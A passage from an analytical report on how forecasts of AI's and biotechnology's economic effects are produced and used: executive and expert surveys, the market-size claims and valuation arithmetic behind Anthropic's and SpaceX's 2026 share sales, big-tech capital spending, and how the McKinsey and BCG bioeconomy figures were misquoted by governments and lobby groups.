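Most of the executives have seen no effect from AI yet, but over the next three years they expect it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut jobs by 0.7 percent. Employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed separately expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' productivity forecast comes to just under 0.5 percentage points a year. That is in the upper part of McKinsey's range for generative AI, 0.1 to 0.6 points, and about four times the 0.12 points implied by the estimate of Acemoglu, the best-known sceptic.

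Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025 how much AI had changed revenue, headcount and other outcomes. The answers implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent in 2025. For 2026 they implied a gain of 1.62 percent at companies with fewer than 500 workers and 2.41 percent at larger ones. The executives expected AI to reduce employment across the economy by less than 0.4 percent that year, or about 500,000 jobs.

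The gains are small, but companies are also spending little on AI. The median small company planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large one $300,000. The median per employee was $357 at small companies and $258 at large ones. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. At about $30 a month, $357 would pay for a year's subscription for each worker and nothing else. Companies spending at that level have hardly begun to reorganise their work around AI.

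The executives also reported larger productivity gains from AI than their sales figures implied. They estimated that AI raised output per worker in 2025 by an average of 2.1 percent in large companies and 1.7 percent in small ones. Yet they credited AI with raising revenue by only 1 percent and 0.5 percent, with almost no change in headcount. These figures are rough because the executives answered in bands such as "1 to 5%". Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects sales that have yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue doesn't capture. They compare it with the "productivity paradox" of earlier technologies, which people recognised as important well before the effects appeared in statistics. Executives who chose to buy AI may also overrate it, and the survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

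McKinsey's own survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, had similar results. Only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. The share of Yotzov's executives who had noticed an effect on jobs or productivity was lower, but the surveys asked different questions, and a company's profit can rise a little without its managers noticing a change in output per worker.

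All three surveys depend on executives' judgement of what AI caused. Revenue per employee can move by several percent in a year because of prices, weather or a lost customer, so few executives could detect an effect of half a percent. Some of the companies reporting no impact probably had a small one.

### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of expert opinion. It reports predictions about the American economy collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. The forecasts can be scored against actual outcomes, because respondents gave their best guesses for 2030 and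 2050. For some outcomes they also gave a range, with a 10 percent chance that the true figure would fall below it and a 10 percent chance that it would fall above it.

The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, and by the same amount around 2050. This was more optimistic than most of the official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Eight of the nine forecasts for the period to 2030 were only 1.9 to 2.1 percent, partly because the population is ageing, and the two long-run forecasts were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The gain that economists expected from AI may therefore be larger than it seems when their forecast is compared with growth over the previous five years, which was 2.4 percent.

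The economists did not expect AI itself to stall. Karger and colleagues asked how likely each of three scenarios for AI in 2030 was. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. The economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent, respectively. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent.

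| Forecast of annual GDP growth, median | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Growth of 3.5 percent would be unusual for the United States today, though growth averaged 4.06 percent between 1951 and 1973. By 2050 it would make the economy about 25 percent larger than growth of 2.5 percent would. The economists also expected that, with rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues compared this with the economists' forecast for slow progress and calculated that AI would cause roughly half of the fall, around 10 million jobs. The economists were very unsure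 about growth under rapid progress, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent for the years around 2050.

Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist's forecast is below the largest consultancy figures. Total factor productivity would grow by 2 percent a year around 2030 and 2.5 percent around 2050, up from about 1 percent now. Allowing for additional capital at Acemoglu's rate would raise the extra 1 to 1.5 points to at most 2.6, compared with McKinsey's top figure of 3.4.

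Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would change growth so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity, and jobs that still need people can limit the gains from automating others. Economists also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Those who predicted the fastest growth mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it would become. New models alone are therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement.

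Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but ended up with 121. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers ran the survey, calls the economists "leading" in its summary, but only two came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers had tried to recruit. The others were younger and more often European than the economists invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this changed little. A bigger problem than the sample is that the answers came before most of the AI progress of 2026. For the slow scenario's programming milestone, 2030 now looks too late.

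### Why slow gains don't settle the question

The same average productivity gain early on can be followed by very different gains later. Suppose that in one economy AI makes workers who use it properly 12 percent more productive, but only one worker in 20 does. In another, every worker uses it and gains 0.6 percent. The average gain would be 0.6 percent in both economies, but the first would still have a large increase to come as adoption spreads, and the second would have almost none.

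The surveys fit the first economy somewhat better, since use and spending are both low. Executives' answers about the past three years also cover models much weaker than today's. But light use could equally mean that people tried AI and found it of limited help. Baslandze and colleagues found that companies not investing in AI often thought the technology was immature. More convincing evidence would be productivity rising faster at the companies that use AI most, by an amount that grows as the models improve.

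Slow adoption is a good reason why potential gains forecast without a date haven't appeared, but it doesn't excuse forecasts that had one. A forecaster who names 2025 is also predicting how fast people will adopt the technology, and the institute's 2013 robotics estimate was wrong about that speed. Among newer forecasts, the finance chiefs' expected gains for 2026 can be compared with their next answers, and the three-year forecast from Yotzov's executives ends around the start of 2029.

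Spending on AI has far exceeded its measured results. If every employer in the United States paid the $357 per worker that the median small company planned for 2026, the total would be about $57 billion for 160 million workers. The Goldman Sachs model mentioned earlier implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital expenditure in the same year. The comparison leaves out consumers, foreign customers and heavy users such as software companies, and a data centre earns money for several years. Even so, the spending makes sense only if customers later buy far more than most do now.

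Baslandze and colleagues found that typical firms rent AI by subscription, while a small group of developers and infrastructure companies makes most of the capital investment. A manager can cancel a $30-a-month tool that doesn't help, but a company can't undo building a data centre. It has to commit the money years before it knows how much customers will pay, so the decision depends on a forecast. None of these surveys shows whether the companies investing in AI used a published forecast or one of their own.

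## How companies use the estimates to raise money

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Managers choose what to put in it, and they can face lawsuits or fines if it misleads investors. A prospectus is therefore good evidence of how a company presents its market and what it has promised to spend, but it doesn't show which numbers persuaded investors to buy.

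### How companies measure their market

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* notes that the company never called its $40 trillion figure for knowledge work a total addressable market. The company wrote that its near-term opportunity was to "expand this value and accelerate economic growth". Taken literally, $40 trillion is the value of the work AI would improve, and the market for AI would be much smaller. If AI made all of that work 10 percent more valuable, the gain would be $4 trillion a year. If customers paid a fifth of that for the software, as in the earlier customer-service example, the whole AI industry would earn $800 billion a year.

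The software company Snowflake estimated its market by the conventional method, multiplying its potential customers by what each might spend. Uber, Airbnb and SpaceX went beyond that method.

| Company | Year | Claimed market | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2019 | $6 trillion | Travel by private car and public transport worldwide |
| Airbnb | 2020 | $3.4 trillion | Short stays, long stays and activities for travellers |
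| SpaceX | 2026 | $28.5 trillion | AI ($26.5 trillion), internet and phone service ($1.6 trillion) and space ($0.37 trillion) |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $40 trillion | The work of knowledge workers worldwide |

One argument for counting labour in market estimates comes from Brunicki, the venture investor quoted earlier, who told Fortune (2026) that if Claude replaces human work from end to end, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". He also thought that cheaper open-source systems could easily erode Anthropic's share. Competition of that kind lowers prices towards the cost of running the software, however much the replaced work used to cost, as with spreadsheets, whose makers never earned the wages of the clerks who had done the sums by hand.

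SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave enough detail in its prospectus for outsiders to check its market estimates. Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed several of the calculations in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*. For home broadband, about 1.75 billion households outside China and Russia paying $42 a month would produce $882 billion a year, close to the prospectus figure of $870 billion. Either figure is around twice what Omdia, a research firm that SpaceX cited, expects all fixed broadband in the world to earn in 2030. For mobile service, 6.5 billion devices at $9.50 a month would produce $741 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's $740 billion. Industry analysts expect the market for satellite service to phones to be worth only $15 billion to $30 billion by 2030.

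About 80 percent of SpaceX's total is a single item, $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications". Cape Fear Advisors traces it to a measure of the entire digital economy, which is far larger than what businesses spend on software. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes valuations of companies, called the bankers' figure of $22 trillion for xAI "more hallucination than estimate".

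SpaceX's prospectus cites 41 sources, including McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group. For broadband and mobile, SpaceX took the number of households and devices from outside research but relied partly on its own expectations about prices and how many people would sign up. The citations make the total market estimate look more independent than it is. SpaceX did warn that its estimates "may prove to be inaccurate".

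### What a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion requires

Before the share sale, people familiar with Anthropic's plans expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Three assumptions are enough to work out how much revenue would justify that:

1. Investors want a return of 10 percent a year. A $2 trillion company must then be worth $5.2 trillion after ten years.
2. The company's profits grow by 3 percent a year from then on. Investors who want 10 percent would pay about 14 times its annual profit, which is 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03). Profit must therefore reach about $363 billion a year.
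3. The company keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue after tax, as a very profitable software company might. Revenue must then be about $1.2 trillion a year.

Damodaran's slides use the same return and profit margin and give nearly the same results, close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature and close to $2 trillion if it takes 15. The table compares the required revenue with the $40 trillion value of knowledge work, both at its 2025 level and with growth of 4 percent a year.

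| Valuation | Years until the market matures | Revenue needed per year | Share of $40 trillion | Share if knowledge work grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 10 | $0.91 trillion | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| $1.5 trillion | 15 | $1.46 trillion | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| $2 trillion | 10 | $1.21 trillion | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| $2 trillion | 15 | $1.95 trillion | 4.9% | 2.7% |

These shares understate how much work Anthropic's models would have to do. They look easily achievable because the total is so large, but they compare a software company's revenue with the value of people's work, and customers will not pay as much for software as the work is worth. If customers pay a fifth of that value, Anthropic's models would have to do between 11 and 24 percent of the world's 2025 knowledge work, or 8 to 14 percent of the larger future amount. All of these figures double if the profit margin is 15 percent.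 If the market for AI is $4 trillion, Anthropic would need 30 percent of it to earn $1.2 trillion in revenue.

Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. To reach $1.2 trillion in ten years, its revenue would have to grow about 33 percent a year. That is far slower than its recent growth, but few companies have grown that fast for so long from such a large base.

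Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion* reports that Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion by assuming revenue of $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5 percent. His best case for revenue that year was $1.5 trillion and his worst was $200 billion. Because that range is so wide, the valuation depends mostly on a guess about the size of the market.

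Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, goes further and argues that nobody can know the inputs. He says he can't tell what the AI industry will look like in five years, and suspects that people who produce trillion-dollar valuations can't either. This is a good objection to a forecast of Anthropic's value, but it is less of a problem for the table, which starts with the price and shows what a buyer has to believe.

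### The share sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 18 November at $83 each, above its indicated range of $70 to $78, and raised about $81 billion. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. The $83 price valued the company at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, depending on the source. When trading opened the next day at $111.50, the company was worth about $2 trillion, counting shares that investors and employees could still claim.

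CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price then fell to a low of $73.85 on 25 November and rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December. The shares reached $126 the next day, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. That was 71 percent above the low. The $40 trillion figure stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain these movements, though it might have raised the starting price. Analysts at banks and brokers, who all had the prospectus, set price targets ranging from $90 to $181.90.

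Some large investors had also advised Anthropic to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion when figures of $2 trillion were circulating, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. They cited unsettled markets, political opposition to data centres and doubts about how soon the big technology companies would profit from AI. Press reports put the market opportunity Anthropic claimed at more than $30 trillion in August and more than $40 trillion in October, but the higher estimate evidently didn't settle the disagreement over its valuation.

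### Zymergen's misleading market claim

Many biotechnology companies went public in 2021, when investors were keen on companies that engineer microbes to make materials and ingredients. Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs microbes for other companies, went public that September at a valuation of about $15 billion. Zymergen had raised about $530 million by going public in April. Its only commercial product was Hyaline, a clear film for the screens of foldable phones and similar devices. In August, the company announced that it expected no product revenue that year, and its shares lost about three quarters of their value in a day.

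In September 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Zymergen had misled investors about Hyaline's market potential and sales prospects. Zymergen, by then bankrupt, agreed to a $30 million penalty.

The regulator could act because Zymergen's claims concerned a particular film, for particular devices, over a set period, and could be checked against actual sales. Anthropic does not promise that it will earn any given part of its $40 trillion figure. A company probably runs less legal risk with a very large general figure than with a modest specific one, even if the specific one is more useful to investors. The Zymergen case is evidence about the link between market claims and fundraising, but it concerned investors' losses, not biological safety.

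### Investing to avoid falling behind

Most of the money for AI comes from companies that were already large. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put planned capital expenditure for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in the same month that, by Bloomberg's count, these four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. These commitments cover data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and some are unrelated to AI.

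These companies can pay for much of the construction from their profits, so they don't need a consultancy's forecast to raise money. On a call with investors in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a different reason for the spending. He said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that if Alphabet built too much, it could use the infrastructure for its other services.

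Economists call spending to protect an existing business defensive investment. Suppose AI might destroy a company's $1 trillion business, and $100 billion of data centres would prevent that. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of destruction is above 10 percent. A manager who gave the trillion-dollar forecasts only a 15 percent chance of being right should still build.

A rival's belief in the forecasts matters almost as much as the company's own, because the company is threatened if the rival builds. In his slides, Damodaran likewise attributes the hundreds of billions spent on AI partly to belief in its promise and partly to fear of missing out. Both remarks concern how companies respond to each other, but neither shows that a published forecast started the process.

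Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, depend more directly on market size. They expect most of their investments to fail, so they need each company to have some chance of becoming enormous, which is impossible in a small market. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, raised $675 million in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.6 billion. In September 2025 it raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion.

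Morgan Stanley published its $5 trillion estimate for humanoids between those two dates, which fits the idea that forecasts attract money. But Figure had raised its $675 million more than a year before that estimate. By the second round, it had also tested its robots in a BMW factory, which could have impressed both investors and analysts.

### Commitments that need revenue

Anthropic's spending commitments total $895.4 billion and run to 2045. About $70 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total is due by December 2030. An early report in The Korea Times, based on a draft of the prospectus, put the amount due in the coming year at $518 billion, but that figure probably covers several years.

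Anthropic must pay for most of its large computing contracts even if it doesn't use the capacity. The newsletter thezvi lists $111 billion of these commitments to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. But either side can cancel Anthropic's $120.5 billion agreement with SpaceX's AI business with 90 days' notice, according to Mint.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. The Korea Times reported that many large customers are not on long-term contracts, and five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic argues that companies will find Claude too embedded in their work to abandon. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, replies that nobody has fully tested this and that businesses may cut spending on AI agents in a recession.

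If Anthropic's commitments total about $440 billion by the end of 2030 and it pays $70 billion in the first year, the remaining $370 billion averages about $114 billion a year. Damodaran reads the prospectus as showing that computing costs had fallen to 48 percent of quarterly revenue. For the payments to stay at that share, revenue would have to average roughly $240 billion a year, three and a half times the current rate.

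Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the share sale and its partners' purchases brought in a total of $107 billion before fees. This money would cover the scheduled payments into 2029 even if revenue covered only its other expenses. However, its bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade, which implies some risk of default.

Some investors are also suppliers. Google is buying shares in Anthropic, which pays Google for computing. A supplier's investment can pay off through sales even if the shares do badly, so it is weaker evidence of belief in a $40 trillion opportunity than an ordinary fund's investment.

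Fixed payments give managers a reason to release products sooner, because each month's delay costs revenue while the bills stay the same. Competition adds to that pressure, since thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless its AI speeds up its own development. On the day of the listing, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take as long as safety required, and the size of a contract doesn't show whether safety or the pressure to release sooner will have more influence.

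### Whether forecasts come before the money

In the AI boom, large investments came before the best-known forecast. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, five months before McKinsey's report on generative AI. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, dates the surge in Nvidia's share price to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, before it published its market figure. The dates suggest that investors reacted to the technology and that consultants then quantified their enthusiasm. They aren't conclusive, because companies also pitch to private investors with market estimates that never become public.

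Companies also have their own evidence of demand. Damodaran lists a shortage of computing capacity among the reasons Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. A company that is turning away work for lack of capacity has good reason to buy more computers, regardless of McKinsey's forecasts.

However, current demand explains next year's purchases much better than it explains a contract that lasts until 2045. Managers need a view of the distant future to sign such a contract, and both prospectuses draw on outside research for that view. Anthropic cited IDC's $22.5 trillion forecast, and SpaceX used a projection of data centre demand from the research institute RAND. Forecasts may therefore affect the length and size of commitments more than the decision to invest at all. A better test would check whether share prices or funding moved on days when a bank changed its forecast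 without any news about the technology.

### Investors who punish spending

Large forecasts don't always persuade investors to accept higher spending. Meta's shares fell by more than 10 percent in a day in April 2024 after the company raised its planned capital expenditure and said that its AI investments would take years to pay off.

Technology shares fell again in early November 2026, when the Nasdaq lost close to 6 percent in a day. This fall is weaker evidence about spending, because it followed elections that made restrictions on data centres more likely. Damodaran thought it showed that investors were starting to distinguish between companies that build data centres, companies that supply the chips and power, and companies that sell AI products. Their interests do differ, because a chipmaker is paid on delivery, while the owner of a data centre needs years of customers and the AI developer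 owes rent throughout.

In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), fund manager Gavin Ezekowitz interpreted the weakness in chip and infrastructure shares as a move away from "investment in compute at any cost". He expected investors to judge companies by what the computers achieve. If he is right, the pressure on AI companies may change but stay as strong, because investors who want results also want products released and sold.

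### Is it a bubble?

The sceptics' main evidence is the gap between spending and revenue. According to finanzen.at's *Can Anthropic Reach $1 Trillion in Revenue in a Decade?* (2026), Damodaran put total revenue from AI products so far at $250 billion to $300 billion, while $4 trillion to $5 trillion is being spent on infrastructure. He said companies will write off a large part of the investment unless revenue reaches trillions.

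He makes the same point with share prices in his slides. If AI product companies are together worth $5 trillion and keep 20 percent of revenue as profit, they need revenue of $5 trillion a year within ten years, or more than $8 trillion if the market takes 15 years to mature. McKinsey estimates that generative AI could save working time worth $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year. AI companies would have to collect between 63 and 82 percent of that value to reach $5 trillion in revenue, which would leave their customers little reason to buy. Either McKinsey's estimate is too low for today's much better AI, which is quite possible, or the companies are collectively overvalued.

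*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at least as fast as it ever has at any company of their size. OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, but four quarters at that rate would still more than quadruple its revenue. Anthropic had also used up only about $9 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by June, so one bad year is unlikely to make it collapse.

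Both sides can be right about different companies. Anthropic could earn enough to justify its price while the owners of half-empty data centres lose heavily. Alternatively, its customers could move to cheaper models and leave it paying for computers it doesn't use. Damodaran sees the second outcome as the main danger in his valuation. He argues that if revenue falls short, profit margins shrink, hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity sits idle, and the risk of default rises. Suppliers counting on Anthropic's payments would then lose revenue too.

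## How governments and lobby groups use the estimates

Companies quote forecasts to investors. Governments and trade associations quote them to legislators and voters, usually to argue for public money, faster product approval or lighter rules, and often on the grounds that China will otherwise win. Several people may have reworded a forecast before it appears in a policy document, and some of their changes alter what the number measures.

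### What happens to a figure when people repeat it

McKinsey was the first to misquote its own 2020 biotechnology estimate of $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year. *The Bio Revolution is changing business and society*, a McKinsey article for the health news site STAT by people who had co-written the original report, left out the words "a year".

In 2021 Matthias Berninger, head of public affairs at Bayer, which sells medicines and seeds, made larger changes in an article for the World Economic Forum. *The biorevolution is kicking off* said that, according to McKinsey, biological innovations "will generate $4 trillion" over the next few decades. The article dropped the low end of McKinsey's range and changed "could" to "will". It also presented McKinsey's top figure of $4 trillion a year as a total for several decades. Over 20 years, that would be $200 billion a year, a twentieth of McKinsey's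 figure, so carelessness is a likelier explanation than deliberate exaggeration.

Another of McKinsey's biotechnology claims became stronger as others repeated it. The firm estimated that science "conceivable today" could address 45 percent of the world's disease burden. Its STAT article put the share for the next ten to 20 years at only 1 to 3 percent, roughly the combined burden of lung, breast and prostate cancer. Berninger repeated the 45 percent but wrote that the science and technology already exist. Four years later, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress created, made the same change. Its *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) gives 45 percent as the share of disease that doctors could treat with "existing biotechnologies". A legislator reading that could easily expect at least 15 times as much from the next two decades as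 McKinsey did.

A writer can also quote a number correctly and still mislead. In SynBioBeta's *New McKinsey Report Sees A $4 Trillion Gold Rush*, John Cumbers, the founder of an industry network, accurately reported McKinsey's estimate of up to $4 trillion a year. He then called the numbers "far bigger than the economic impact of the internet", but he was comparing biotechnology's potential benefits with $1.5 trillion of benefits that the internet had already produced in 2010. By his own account, the market for synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to make useful products, was then worth $5 billion to $15 billion. Cumbers disclosed that some companies he writes about sponsor his conference.

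News coverage of generative AI had similar problems. McKinsey attributed 75 percent of the value to four business areas, but O'Sullivan, who had presented its total for all AI as market revenue, reported this as 75 percent of "total profits". The World Economic Forum republished McKinsey's summary by Yee, Chui and colleagues in *How generative AI could add trillions to the global economy*. Their text gives no date for the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, but the picture caption adds "by 2040". The caption writer probably took that date from McKinsey's separate estimate of productivity growth.

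### The $30 trillion bioeconomy

The most influential biotechnology figure of recent years came from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Its researchers wrote in Fortune (2021) that synthetic biology could disrupt industries worth $28 trillion by 2030. The full study, *Synthetic Biology Is About to Disrupt Your Industry* (Candelon, Gombeaud and colleagues, February 2022), estimated that by the end of the decade companies could use the technology extensively in manufacturing industries that account for over a third of global output, or just under $30 trillion.

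The $30 trillion is therefore the size of the industries, including everything they would still make without biology. One of BCG's examples is BDO, a chemical used in plastics and spandex, which was a $5 billion industry in 2020. Companies were building a factory to make 65,000 tons of BDO a year from plant sugars, which would add about 6 percent to the more than a million tons a year made by the five leading manufacturers. A total based on affected industries would include the whole $5 billion.

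Candelon and colleagues wrote that more than 90 percent of synthetic biology technologies fail because companies cannot produce at scale. They acknowledged that their analysis did not address whether society would accept the products. They also advised early adopters to "shape the narrative and regulations" in the industry's favour.

Four American bodies then used the number or a similar one. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, included it in a national strategy, Hodgson, Alper and Maxon's *The U.S. Bioeconomy* (2022). The White House used it to introduce President Biden's executive order on biotechnology in September 2022, first on a call with reporters (*Background Press Call on President Biden's Executive Order*, 2022) and then in written material, which the trade journalist Krueger described in *Biden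 issues executive order on biotechnology, biomanufacturing* (2022). NSCEB repeated the figure in 2025. The Council on Competitiveness, a group of business, university and labour leaders, gave a similar figure in its *Bioeconomy Concept Paper* (2026).

| Date | Source | What the $30 trillion is |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Candelon and colleagues | Output of industries where companies could use synthetic biology |
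| April 2022 | Hodgson and colleagues | The most that a future global bioeconomy "will be worth" |
| 11 September 2022 | White House call | Output of industries where companies could use engineered biology |
| 13 September 2022 | Krueger, on the White House's written version | Output that bioengineering itself could account for |
| April 2025 | NSCEB | Value of the industries that will use biomanufacturing extensively |
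| 2026 | Council on Competitiveness | Size of the global bioeconomy in 2050 |

The biggest change came in April 2022, when Hodgson and colleagues described a future bioeconomy worth "somewhere between $4 trillion and $30 trillion", citing McKinsey for one end and BCG for the other. McKinsey had estimated the value that new uses could create in a year, while BCG had added up the output of whole industries. Because these estimates measure different things, the interval between them is meaningless as a range of likely values.

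Journalists and lobbyists then chose which figures from the range to quote. The press release, as published by Renewable Carbon, referred to "what could be a $30 trillion global industry". Axios' *Engineering an economy built by biology* gave both figures for 2030. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's main American trade association, used the lower one, and its newsletter (BIO) urged investment so that the United States could capture most of a projected $4 trillion global industry. On an earlier web page, Schmidt Futures had written that the American bioeconomy alone might approach $4 trillion.

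The White House officials on the call described BCG's estimate correctly, but the written version that Krueger reported, in which bioengineering could account for over a third of the output of manufacturing industries, is wrong. It treats everything those industries make as a product of biology. It also equates $30 trillion with a third of manufacturing output, when BCG meant a third of world output.

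By 2026 the Council on Competitiveness was describing a $4 trillion bioeconomy that would grow to $30 trillion by 2050. The council may have used another forecast. If it used the 2022 range, it presented two incompatible estimates of the future as starting and ending values. BCG continued to describe the $30 trillion figure correctly. Its *What's Your Synthetic Biology Strategy?*, published a year after the original study, still gives the figure as the size of the sectors that synthetic biology could affect.

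### Whether the number decided American policy

The 2022 executive order launched a national biotechnology and biomanufacturing initiative, and officials quoted the $30 trillion figure near the start of their call. The order of events suggests the figure did not produce the policy. In October 2021 the White House science office asked for public comments on a manufacturing plan that included biomanufacturing, and that November the president's science advisers named the field a priority for competitiveness. Both came before BCG's full study, though after the preview in Fortune. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which mostly subsidised semiconductors but also called on the administration to write a biotechnology strategy. An official on the call said the order delivered "early" on what that law required.

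A reporter then asked whether biotechnology would receive four or five times as much as semiconductors, since its share of the economy was that much larger. The official replied that the government didn't set funding in proportion to the bioeconomy's size. Congress had paid for chip factories, the official said, because foreign subsidies made it 20 to 30 percent more expensive to manufacture in the United States, and biotechnology did not have quite the same problem. Two days after the order, the White House's *The United States Announces New Investments and Resources* (2022) put the funding at more than $2 billion. The official's answer is unusually direct evidence that officials used a figure to introduce a decision but not to set the budget. It is still their own account, and a large number may have helped put biotechnology on the agenda.

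In one case, a group did use an estimate to decide how much money to ask for. Hodgson and colleagues proposed a research initiative of at least $1.1 billion over five years and explained the sum in an endnote. They started with the semiconductor research spending proposed in the CHIPS Act, which they put at $30 million a year. Semiconductors made up 1.2 percent of American GDP and the bioeconomy could potentially make up 7.4 percent, so they scaled the spending up in proportion and allowed for inflation, which gave $223 million a year for biotechnology.

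The comparison used biotechnology's potential share and semiconductors' actual share. The 7.4 percent included products that companies could make biologically with existing technology but mostly do not. The same report puts the bioeconomy's current share at 5.1 percent or more, which would give about $154 million a year, or $770 million over five years. Using the potential figure added about $350 million to the request. The report's other large request, $1.2 billion for 12 to 15 production facilities, is based on construction costs and does not depend on the industry's estimated value.

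NSCEB asked for much more in 2025, at least $15 billion over five years. It built the budget from a table of costs for each recommendation, such as $32 million for a national coordination office. The $30 trillion estimate appears in a passage about supply chains and is not used in the budget. The commission mainly argues that China has made biotechnology a priority for 20 years and that the United States has about three years to respond. Its stated goal is to "outrun and slow down Beijing".

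The commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, had backed large research budgets before either forecast was in wide use. In May 2020, the month of McKinsey's biotechnology report, he co-sponsored the Endless Frontier Act, a $100 billion research bill that covered synthetic biology. Given that record, he would probably have asked for billions even without a trillion-dollar figure. The figure may still have mattered to colleagues who knew less about the subject.

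NSCEB's safety proposals are mixed. It asked Congress to create simple routes to market and to exempt familiar products from "unnecessary regulation". It also asked for more work on safe and secure research, and for international biosafety standards, with China's involvement where prudent. The 2022 initiative also had a part on reducing biological risks, and the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Innovation* (2022) described ethical and responsible use as a requirement. Neither document is evidence that large forecasts made officials abandon safety, but NSCEB's calls for speed and care could easily conflict when an agency has to decide which products count as familiar.

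### Lobbying with the high case

Trade associations have a more obvious interest in large numbers than governments do. Pharma Manufacturing's *US bioeconomy in food, agriculture, and manufacturing could reach $416B by 2030* describes an estimate by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization and the consultancy Kearney. The $416 billion is the high case for 2030, up from an estimated $237 billion in 2025, and the low case is $295 billion. The low case requires growth of 4.5 percent a year, which would be unremarkable, and the high case requires 12 percent.

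An official of the association said that the findings underlined the "urgency of public policies and investments" that would realise the industry's full potential. A range can help make this argument, because readers may take the gap between the cases, $121 billion a year, as the gain from good policy. That conclusion requires evidence that policy explains the gap, which customers' demand, the price of oil or the cost of fermentation could explain just as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Investments the U.S. Should Make in the Bioeconomy Right Now* also argues for public investment, citing a bioeconomy "expected" to reach $400 billion by 2030. If that figure is the association's high case rounded down, the paper presents the optimistic scenario as the central forecast.

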